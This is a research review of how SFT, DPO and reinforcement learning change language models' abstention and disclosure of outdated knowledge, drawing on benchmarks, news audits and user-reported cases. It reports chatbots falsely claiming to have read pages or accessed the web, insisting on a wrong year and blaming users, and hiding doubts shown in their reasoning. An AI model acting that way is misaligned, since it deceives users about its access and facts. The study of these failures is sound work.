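In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released the model after each stage. For DPO, they compared answers from their own SFT model with answers from other models. In RLVR, they rewarded the model only for verifiably correct answers, on tasks such as mathematics and following precise instructions.

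Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies. The table gives averages over all their datasets. "Abstained" is how often the model abstained on questions where it should have, and "correct" is its accuracy on answerable questions.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, abstained | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 8B, correct | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
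| 70B, abstained | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 70B, correct | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

DPO raised abstention by 10 percentage points in both models, which multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 1.5. A simple version of the hypothesis, that any preference training makes models admit their limits less often, predicts the opposite. DPO also made the answers more appealing. It raised the largest Tülu 3 model's win rate from 30% to 50% on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test that model.

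SFT improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it when a question lacked necessary details, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The decline after RLVR was small, and at 70B much of it could be due to rounding.

The training also made the 8B model abstain more often on stale questions labeled as answerable in the benchmark. Some of those abstentions were probably needless caveats, but others may have been sensible warnings about facts that had changed between the model's cutoff and October 2024. The higher overall abstention rate therefore doesn't show how much more often the model gave useful warnings.

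### Why the result says little about human raters

Zamaraeva and colleagues note that an LLM, GPT-4o, judged the responses in Tülu 3's preference data and rated honesty as well as helpfulness. It may therefore have rewarded admissions of ignorance that an Arena voter would reject. The result shows that preference training can increase abstention, but training on people's choices might still reduce it.

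The training data also included CoCoNot's training examples, and AbstentionBench includes other questions from CoCoNot. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the results for Tülu 3. Practice on similar questions could explain some of the improvement, even if the other comparisons pushed the model toward bare answers.

The increase is also surprising because Movva and colleagues found that answers in the Tülu 3 preference data did worse when they referred to the model being an AI and to its abilities or limits. DPO may have mainly increased other kinds of abstention. A model can correct a false premise or ask for a missing detail without mentioning itself, and the averages in the table combine these responses with warnings about old information. Or judges may have disliked needless references to AI but accepted them when a question needed current data.

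### Models trained on people's choices

Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with their Instruct versions comes closer to testing the effect of human preferences. Meta trained the Instruct models in repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, using preference data from human annotators. Average abstention on the benchmark was again higher after training, rising from 44% to 66% for the 8B model and from 49% to 64% for the 70B model. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the annotators' choices from the effect of the example answers in SFT.

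The 8B Instruct model abstained on 95% of the stale questions in the full benchmark and 74% in a smaller version with up to 100 questions per dataset. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training necessarily removes staleness disclosures. But the model had some help, because Kirichenko and colleagues used each model's standard chat format, and the one for Llama 3.1 includes the model's cutoff date. Llama's developers may also have included many disclosures in the SFT examples, and DPO could have removed some of them while leaving the final rate high.

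Earlier chatbots also often disclosed their limits. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on human feedback when Vu and colleagues ran FreshQA in April 2023. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT refused 16%. Many of their other answers began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". The difference between two models from one company suggests that training on human feedback doesn't by itself determine how often a model discloses its limits. Without results from before that training, we can't tell whether it made either model disclose them more or less.

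Vu and colleagues' grading gave developers little reason to keep such phrases. A model got credit only for a confident, definitive answer or one from which the correct answer was obvious. Under the stricter of their two standards, an answer with a warning that it might be outdated could get credit only if the fact had evidently not changed. An outdated name got no credit with or without a warning, so adding one could only lose the model credit. FreshQA's original grading creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. AbstentionBench uses some of the same questions but rewards caution.

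No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests a model immediately before and after training on human preferences to compare how often it discloses that its information may be out of date. That comparison would require both versions of the model, preference data from people, and no supervised fine-tuning on new examples between the two versions.

### Preference training that rewards disclosure

If LLM judges reward disclosure, DPO can greatly increase it. In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) built HoneSet, 930 requests that a chatbot without tools can't properly fulfill. One of its six categories covers requests for the latest information, such as a YouTube channel's current number of subscribers. The researchers think a good answer explains the limit and suggests how to find the information.

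They first improved the models' answers without any training, by prompting a model to describe what was confusing about a request and then to rewrite its answer using that description and a set of principles. The share of answers an LLM judge rated honest rose from 61% to 87% for Llama 3 70B and reached 100% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Gao and colleagues then used the original and rewritten answers to train two smaller models with DPO, in two stages of 1,000 pairs each. In the first stage, one answer in each pair was honest and the other wasn't, and neither scored well overall. In the second, both answers were honest, and the preferred one scored higher on honesty and helpfulness combined. The table shows the results on 120 requests kept out of the training data.

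| Model and measure | Before | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, honest answers | 49% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B, score for latest information (out of 10) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Mistral 7B, honest answers | 33% | 58% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, score for latest information (out of 10) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Most of the improvement on requests for the latest information came in the second stage. This may be because the score also rewards clear explanations and useful guidance, so it can rise when disclosures become more helpful, even if they don't become more frequent. The latest-information scores appear to come from only 20 requests per model. Because the researchers used an LLM judge both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, part of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

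The training slightly lowered one model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, from 7.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. These results don't show how often the models began to add needless caveats. Every request in HoneSet calls for an admission of some limit, so a chatbot that mentioned its lack of live data in every answer, even when asked for gold's chemical symbol, could do well on the latest-information requests.

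HoneSet and Tülu 3 suggest that the effect of preference training depends heavily on what the judges reward, as the formula from the theoretical argument predicts. Neither tests the hypothesis about people, because neither used preferences supplied by people. Developers could use similar preference pairs to teach a chatbot to say what date its information is from, or try to correct the reward model as Fein and colleagues did for hedges.

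### Rewards for correct answers

Training for correct answers may threaten disclosure more than training on preferences does. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Llama 3.3 70B rightly abstained on 66% of questions, and the version trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model did so on 46%. Qwen2.5 32B rightly abstained on 71%, and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43%. The average loss was 24 percentage points, far more than the 1 or 2 points that Tülu 3 lost in RLVR.

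These comparisons don't directly measure the effect of RLVR, because the Llama version learned by imitating R1's output. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a comparison of R1 with V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model. R1 abstained less often than V3 on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The difference was largest on a multiple-choice test, where V3 abstained on 31% of the unanswerable questions and R1 on 9%. R1 was also more accurate on the answerable ones.

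Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definitive answer. In one example, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that a question about a sliding ladder didn't give the ladder's length, then tried several lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice options. The equivalent for gold would be a model that notes in its reasoning that its price is from June but tells the user only the price, so a user who doesn't read the reasoning gets no warning. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on mathematics and science questions, but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

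Accuracy and abstention also conflicted on FreshQA, where models that answered more of the answerable questions correctly tended to abstain less on the stale ones. A model that readily gives definite answers would do both, because it would answer correctly when its information is current and mislead users when it is outdated. But this is a correlation across models from several developers, so it doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

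These results suggest an alternative to the hypothesis about raters' taste. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize, a program that checks mathematical answers gives no reward for "I don't know". A model trained with such a program could learn to always give an answer, even to questions about current facts. This is less certain for stale knowledge in particular, because the 24-point loss is an average over all kinds of unanswerable questions.

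Kirichenko and colleagues could still get the models to abstain more often with instructions that gave a cutoff of December 2023, allowed the model to mention the cutoff when relevant and told it not to guess if the evidence was insufficient. This worked for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in needless abstentions. The training had evidently changed the models' default behavior more than their ability to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt, though, that instructions can fix the models' weak reasoning about uncertainty.

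### Rewards for abstaining

If rewards for correct answers discourage abstention, developers could also reward a model for abstaining when it should. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tried this with TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that hold for limited periods. Each question comes with a document, and the right response is "No Answer" if the document doesn't answer it. For example, a question might be who was married to a certain actress in a year when she had no husband. TimeQA therefore tests whether a model can detect that a document lacks an answer, which is different from detecting that its own knowledge is old.

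SFT made the models overconfident. They gave fewer needless "No Answer" responses than before training, but also fewer correct "No Answer" responses. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. On easier questions, which state dates explicitly, it recognized more of the unanswerable cases than after SFT alone. On harder questions, which use expressions such as "early 1980s", it answered more of the unanswerable cases. It still gave exactly correct answers more often than GPT-4o on both sets.

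The share of unanswerable training questions also mattered. The model earned 1 point for a correct "No Answer", up to 2 for a good answer to an answerable question, and nothing for answering when it should have abstained or abstaining when it should have answered. In the easier set, only 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would average 0.124 points. A model that always answered would do better if it averaged more than about 0.14 points on the answerable questions. If half of the questions were unanswerable, it would need to average more than 1 point. This helps explain why the model rarely abstained with the original mix and always abstained when the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%. A developer who wants a model to give useful staleness disclosures faces the same difficulty in choosing how many training questions should call for a disclosure.

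Abstention didn't transfer well to other subjects. Before training, the 1.5B model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, though it also abstained on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it correctly abstained on only 11. SFT had less extreme effects, and the 7B model improved, from 193 correct abstentions to 1,062. Teaching a chatbot to abstain in one setting may therefore make it answer more questions it should decline in another, so a developer can't assume that training it to abstain when a document lacks the answer will also teach it to disclose that its own knowledge is old.

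Liang and colleagues had more success with Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5. They began with SFT on examples that included abstentions, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know". The table shows how the model and several variants did on the researchers' own test.

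| Version of the model | Abstained when it should | Abstained needlessly | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| SFT only | 52% | 17% | 55% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning (Abstain-R1) | 68% | 20% | 57% |
| Same, with no penalty for needless abstention | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4% | 0.5% | 68% |

With the full reward, correct abstentions increased by 59 percentage points and needless ones by less than 2. Without the penalty, the model abstained more often when it should, but needless abstentions nearly doubled. Developers who look only at accuracy would choose the version trained without unanswerable questions, which was the most accurate on answerable ones but almost never abstained.

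The improvement carried over, though it was smaller, to two tests that Liang and colleagues hadn't used in training. Correct abstentions rose from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other. They note that SFT-only methods, in which they include CoCoNot's, often fail when questions differ from the training examples.

None of these tests measured whether models disclose that their information may be out of date, but the reward for explaining what is missing could be adapted to do so. Asked for the price of gold, a model might earn the full reward by stating that it has no price after June 2025. Getting it to give the June price as well would take a further reward, since Abstain-R1 rewards only "I don't know" followed by an explanation. The penalty would also need care. If an outdated answer key still listed a former CEO, a model would lose a point for correctly doubting that the person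 still held the job.

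## Changes in deployed chatbots and their other possible causes

Chatbots decline far fewer questions about the news than they did in 2024. The best-known figures come from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) by NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, including to AI developers. In its tests, ten leading chatbots declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

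The audits didn't count how often chatbots warned that their information might be out of date. The audits' figures seem to match the last step of the hypothesis, in which users get wrong answers from chatbots that have stopped admitting their limits, but several causes besides preference training could have produced the same figures.

### What NewsGuard counts

Each audit uses ten false claims spreading online at the time, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each claim, so every chatbot receives 30. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true and asks for details, and one is designed to elicit misinformation. Analysts label an answer a debunk if it refutes the claim, a non-response if it says something like "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", and misinformation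 if it repeats the claim, with or without a caveat.

Under these rules, a chatbot that repeats a false claim gets the same label whether or not it warns that its information ends in 2023. A correct debunk also counts as a debunk with or without that warning. The fall to zero therefore shows that chatbots stopped declining to answer, but they may still have added caveats.

Non-responses also had several causes. NewsGuard mentions chatbots that cited data cutoffs and chatbots that wouldn't discuss sensitive topics, and its totals combine the two. Some non-responses may have been sensible refusals, since a third of the prompts ask for propaganda.

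The errors also differ from stale answers. In June 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. The claim was false and six days old, and Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Established outlets such as *The Telegraph* had published it, so it was easy to find online. A warning about old training data wouldn't have helped, because the misleading information was new.

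### The monthly figures

The comparison between the two Augusts leaves out the audits in between, so the table adds other months for which NewsGuard published all three rates. The August 2024 rates come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), the second report in a monthly series. The audits from March to July 2025 included an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek.

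| Monthly report | Non-response | False claim repeated | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 22% | 25% | 54% |
| March 2025 | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 13% | 28% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 12% | 28% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

Non-responses fell fairly steadily, so that trend is probably real. The rate of false claims went up and down. It doubled from one August to the next but fell from 30% to 20% between the two Julys. With only ten claims in each audit, a single false claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the month's rate. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also warns that repeating an audit some weeks later will probably give different results, partly because fact-checks have appeared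 online in the meantime.

Debunks also rose between the two Augusts, from 51% to 65%. That increase accounts for 14 of the 31 percentage points by which non-responses fell, and a rise in false claims accounts for the other 17. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that a broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

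NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false claim rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots, well within the range of the earlier months. It gives no non-response rate, so the published figures don't show whether chatbots have started declining to answer again.

### Web search and a change of policy

NewsGuard attributes the trend to web search. A chatbot that can look up this week's news no longer needs to cite a data cutoff, but it can pick up falsehoods from the pages it finds. NewsGuard had already warned in a March 2025 report that chatbots with search were citing unreliable sites with trustworthy-sounding names. If this explanation is right, many of the disclosures that chatbots stopped making were no longer needed.

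Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers gave chatbots access to the web and, separately, made them decline fewer prompts. According to Axios, most chatbots in 2024 had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics. That seems too strong, since the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits answered about 70% of such prompts that year. But if developers chose to make chatbots decline less often, the non-response rate would fall whether or not the chatbots could search the web.

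The results for individual chatbots also can't be explained simply by false answers replacing refusals. Perplexity, which is built around web search, debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to replace. A year later, The Decoder reports, it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 answers (47%). Neither the arrival of search nor a new willingness to answer can explain that change. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, notes that NewsGuard offered no explanation beyond users' complaints on Reddit.

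Claude's rate of repeating falsehoods stayed at 10% and that of Mistral's Le Chat at 37%, although neither declined any prompt in 2025. If they had declined some the year before, they must have replaced those refusals with debunks. A chatbot can evidently stop declining without repeating more falsehoods, at least on a sample of 30 prompts.

### A more favorable test in 2026

In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard helped the US broadcaster NPR with a similar test of six chatbots, all with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

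NPR put the same questions to four search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. On these questions, therefore, using a chatbot with search didn't leave people worse off than searching for themselves.

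The results don't necessarily show an improvement since August 2025, because NPR left out the prompts that try to produce misinformation and chose the six most widely used chatbots in the US. Five of those six averaged 29% in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, compared with 35% for all ten chatbots, because the group excludes Perplexity and the worst performer, Inflection's Pi.

The test does show that chatbots still gave caveats. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The chatbot added in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as debunks, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat so far down does much good. Under NewsGuard's rules, this answer would count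 as misinformation, so a table of monthly rates would not show the caveat, even though it was accurate and could have helped a careful reader.

### Outdated answers about voting

Questions about voting are more relevant to staleness than false narratives are, because deadlines and rules change from one election to the next. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* on how seven AI tools answered common questions about 63 close races in the US midterms. The nonprofit commissioned the research from the firm Dewey Digital, which took its prompts from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

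In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covered an earlier study, which found that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The 13.9% figure excludes answers that were only incomplete, so the difference between the two results doesn't show an improvement.

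These results support only half of the last link. Users did get outdated answers, but the nonprofit's figures don't show how many of those answers carried a warning. An old registration deadline counts as an error whether or not the answer also advises checking with the county office. The figures also combine outdated facts with claims that were never true.

Refusals were still common in this test. For a set of voting questions asked in both languages, 32% of the Spanish responses and 14% of the English ones were a refusal, an error message or no answer. NewsGuard's rate of zero therefore doesn't hold for every subject, and companies may have kept stricter rules for elections than for other news. According to Nix, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude began answering more election questions in 2026, which suggests such rules also change over time.

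### Medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers, another kind of caveat, have also declined sharply. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 26.3% of language models' answers to a set of 500 health questions contained a disclaimer in 2022 and 0.97% did in 2025. A linear fit to the four yearly averages gives a decline of 8.1 percentage points a year. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that every model used disclaimers less often over the period.

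Mental health accounted for much of the starting figure. The rates by type of question were:

| Type of question | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% |
| Test results | 9.6% |
| Medication safety and drug interactions | 0.3% |

These five rates average 26.3%, so they evidently describe the 2022 models. Excluding mental health, the average is about 13%. Even these early models almost never added a disclaimer to answers about drug interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous, so disclaimers were not simply most common where they were most needed.

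A disclaimer in this study had to say that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor didn't count, as EMARKETER notes. A second study shows how much that definition matters. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. The advice grew more urgent as symptoms became more serious.

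The two results for 2025 are compatible. A model can leave out "I'm not a doctor" and still write "You should have this checked this week", which is more useful to a patient. But Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so their figures don't show how many answers also contained a plain disclaimer. Their patients all had undiagnosed symptoms, which call for a referral more often than a question about drug interactions does. They also tested the models on a single day. It isn't clear whether referrals replaced disclaimers or were already common.

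Staleness disclosures could change in the same way. "My knowledge ends in June 2025" might disappear from answers about gold prices while "Check a live price before you buy" remains. A researcher who counted only statements about the model would report a sharp drop in disclosures, even though the reader would still know to check the price. But without the date, the reader couldn't tell how old the quoted price was.

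### When users assumed that a chatbot could go online

Records of real conversations suggest that earlier chatbots didn't reliably admit what they couldn't do, contrary to the impression the audits may give. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined Python programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website that gave the models no web access or other tools.

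Researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations for signs that the user had misunderstood what the chatbot could do, then reviewed the candidates by hand. In 221 conversations, the user expected the chatbot to read a web page or another online source. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access" found an explicit refusal in only about 56 of these 221 (25.3%).

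O'Brien and colleagues didn't count the kinds of response in the other 165, but they describe several. Sometimes the model answered with a qualification. When asked for a program to extract data from a particular site, it invented the names of the page's elements and added that the user might need to adapt them. The search for refusals would miss that kind of admission, so 25.3% probably understates how often the model was candid. In other cases the model gave no warning. For example, it wrote a program for an online weather dataset with columns that the file didn't contain, and when the program failed, it told the user to check the data.

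The model also made presence claims. It gave one user "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page, and it told another that it had reviewed a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some users noticed and objected. These claims date from before most chatbots could search the web, so search can't be their only cause.

The same pattern appeared when users asked for the latest version of a programming library, though there were only six such conversations. In three, the model mentioned its training cutoff and then answered, and in the other three it gave no warning. In two of the three without a warning, the user later had trouble with the code, and one of these users worked out that it relied on an outdated version.

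Refusals were much more common, at 62.9%, when users asked for something other than text, such as a picture. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can easily fake having read a page but can't fake a picture in a text-only chat. This fits the earlier argument about raters who can't check. But the researchers' rules exaggerate the difference by excluding many users who had accepted a program in place of a picture.

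Users also repeated the mistake more often when the failure was hard to see. Of the IP addresses from which someone had assumed the chatbot had web access, 18% were the source of more than one such conversation, compared with none for pictures. People who got an invented summary may have kept believing that the chatbot could read links. Or people who met a refusal may have stopped using the site, and so would be missing from later records.

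### Which causes the trends can separate

Each possible cause should leave its mark in a different place.

| Possible cause | Where disclosure should fall |
|---|---|
| Web search | When the chatbot can search, but not when the same model has search turned off |
| Company policy in written instructions | In the company's own app, but not when other developers use the model with their own instructions |
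| Removal of cutoff statements from training data | In the model after SFT, before any preference training |
| Training on people's choices | Between the SFT model and the model trained on those choices |

NewsGuard tests finished products with their features and instructions in place, so any of these causes could produce the same fall in non-responses. The causes can also work together, since a company that adds search has good reason to rewrite its instructions and update its training examples at the same time.

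Web search gives developers little reason to remove "I'm not a doctor", since looking things up doesn't make a chatbot a doctor. The decline in that phrase in the medical figures therefore suggests a broader shift away from statements about the model's own limits. Preference training could have caused the shift, and the LLM judges behind Tülu 3's data did tend to reject such statements. Developers could also have decided that the phrase was useless, or that their newer models gave good enough medical answers without it.

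Two results described earlier show that written instructions can change disclosure without any training. Asking ChatGPT for only a name removed its warning about its last update, and an instruction that stated the cutoff and allowed the model to mention it made models abstain more often. A company could quickly make its chatbot mention its cutoff less often by adding a line like Anthropic's, which tells Claude Fable 5.1 to mention its cutoff only when relevant. A monthly audit would record the drop but not the reason for it.

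Reis and colleagues' test separates the effects of instructions from those of training better than the audits do. They used the companies' developer interfaces, and their only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant". The advice to see a doctor must therefore have come mostly from the models' training. The models still gave this advice after whatever preference training the companies had used, so such training probably doesn't remove every kind of caution.

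It is harder for outsiders to detect whether developers have removed cutoff statements from training data. Von Recum and colleagues noted that some makers of public datasets delete refusals so that their models will refuse less. Developers have a further reason to delete cutoff statements, because many training examples come from other chatbots, and an answer that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" would teach a new model the wrong date. Such copying may be why gpt-oss-120b gives September 2021 as its cutoff, almost three years before the one its developer states. Deleting these examples would make a model less likely to misstate its cutoff, but it would also leave the model fewer examples of how to disclose that its information may be out of date.

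Researchers would need the model as it stood after SFT to separate the effect of such deletions from the effect of people's choices. The makers of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits generally don't release that version.

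## Cases in which chatbots misjudged the date or claimed access they lacked

Individual cases often preserve details that an audit's totals leave out, such as the exact question, the wording of the answer and whether the chatbot could search the web. These details can help show whether preference training is a likely cause of an error, or whether the error came from the text the model learned from, a missing tool or the product's design. But cases can't replace the missing comparison of a model before and after preference training, and they are a poor guide to how often these errors happen, since people mostly share the strangest exchanges.

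### Former officeholders presented as current

In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran the study and published it as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Outdated information was one of the most common factual errors. Three answers to the question "Who is the Pope?" were outdated, although Pope Francis had died more than five weeks earlier.

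| Chatbot | Answer | Pages it cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 28 May | Francis is the current leader of the Catholic Church | A page from Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, and Wikipedia's article about Yle |
| Gemini, 29 May | Francis is the current pope | None |
| Copilot, 30 May | Francis is the current pope, and he died on 21 April 2025 | Dutch Wikipedia's article about Francis |

Copilot gave the date of the pope's death but failed to conclude that he was no longer pope, so neither a knowledge cutoff nor a missing tool explains its answer. ChatGPT's citations suggest that it had searched too, but the Wikipedia article it cited was unrelated to the question. The journalists had asked each chatbot to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may have steered the search away from better pages. Gemini advised the user to look for articles about Francis on the Dutch broadcaster's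 site, but gave no reason to doubt its answer.

ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. Other answers relied on old sources. Copilot, for example, cited a BBC article from 2006 when it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. A caveat about the model's training data wouldn't have helped there, because the reader needed to know the article's age.

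The chatbots refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions. The EBU links their overconfidence to the argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing, but the study didn't test this explanation. In the BBC's part of the research, refusals fell from 13 to one between two rounds about six months apart. However, 12 of the 13 had come from Gemini, and the BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some chatbots.

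New information can lead a chatbot to make an outdated claim. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims shortly before publishing articles on them, then asked again afterwards. Grok correctly answered that Keir Starmer hadn't banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the remark but wrongly added that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York. It may have combined the new article with older knowledge.

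X did not comment on Grok's errors. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. The choice of interface matters for questions about time, because a company's own app may give the model the date and a search tool.

### Insisting that an earlier year is the current one

Some chatbots have misjudged the date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model was trained on data only through 2024 and had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model kept replying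 that it was 2024 until it could run a Google search. It then wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

That spring, users had reported similar behavior by Gemini 2.5 in posts on Google's developer forum. In the thread *Time craziness from the past*, a user told the model that it was 29 March 2025. The model insisted that it was May 2024 and called the user's date hypothetical. When the user linked to a website that shows the time, the model replied that it could open the page and that the page confirmed May 2024. It had either not read the page or misreported it, so besides denying the date, it appears to have claimed access it lacked.

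Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes how the model came across dates from 2025 while helping with a script and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologized at once but still assumed it was 2024, writing that it was "looking at a calendar" and that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

The assumption can also affect work when nobody asks about the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because the text was set in 2025.

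Pretraining offers a simple explanation. A model learns from text written before its cutoff, where later dates appear mostly in forecasts, fiction and mistakes. When a user mentions a later date, the model has some reason to treat it as a forecast, fiction or a mistake too. A reply in the thread about March 2025 adds that a model has no internal clock, so it treats the day its training stopped as the present unless someone gives it the date.

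A preference for answers that sound current doesn't by itself predict that a model will dispute the date. A model that had learned to sound current should accept the user's date and present its old facts as true on that day. Raters can also recognize a wrong year without looking anything up, so the chance of catching the error in the earlier calculation would be close to 1, and training should discourage the denial if it came up often enough. If raters like models that agree with them, as research on sycophancy suggests, they have a further reason to reject a model that disputes the date.

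Preference training could still contribute indirectly by teaching a model to leave out "this may have happened after my training data end", the most useful response to an unfamiliar event. None of these cases includes a comparison with an earlier version of the model, so they can't show whether this happened.

Giving a chatbot the date doesn't always prevent the mistake. In February 2023 a user asked Bing's new chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and it replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023, according to the blogger Simon Willison. It then said that February 2023 came before December 2022, and later said it was "very confident" the year was 2022, as Fortune (2023) reports. It also suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning.

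Bing's chatbot defended an outdated answer by saying it had access to the web, the news, a calendar and the time, according to Uproxx's *Bing’s New AI Chatbot Is Apparently Gaslighting Users*. Silicon Republic cautioned that the shared conversations were hard to confirm, although several users and news sites had reported similar replies.

The exchange fits the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a model can state the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) reports that Google's search AI later made a similar mistake, denying that it was 2025, and that Google had fixed the error by 30 May of that year. Both systems belonged to search engines, so a search tool alone doesn't guarantee that a model will get the year right.

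### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." *Wired* described such answers as expected, because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024.

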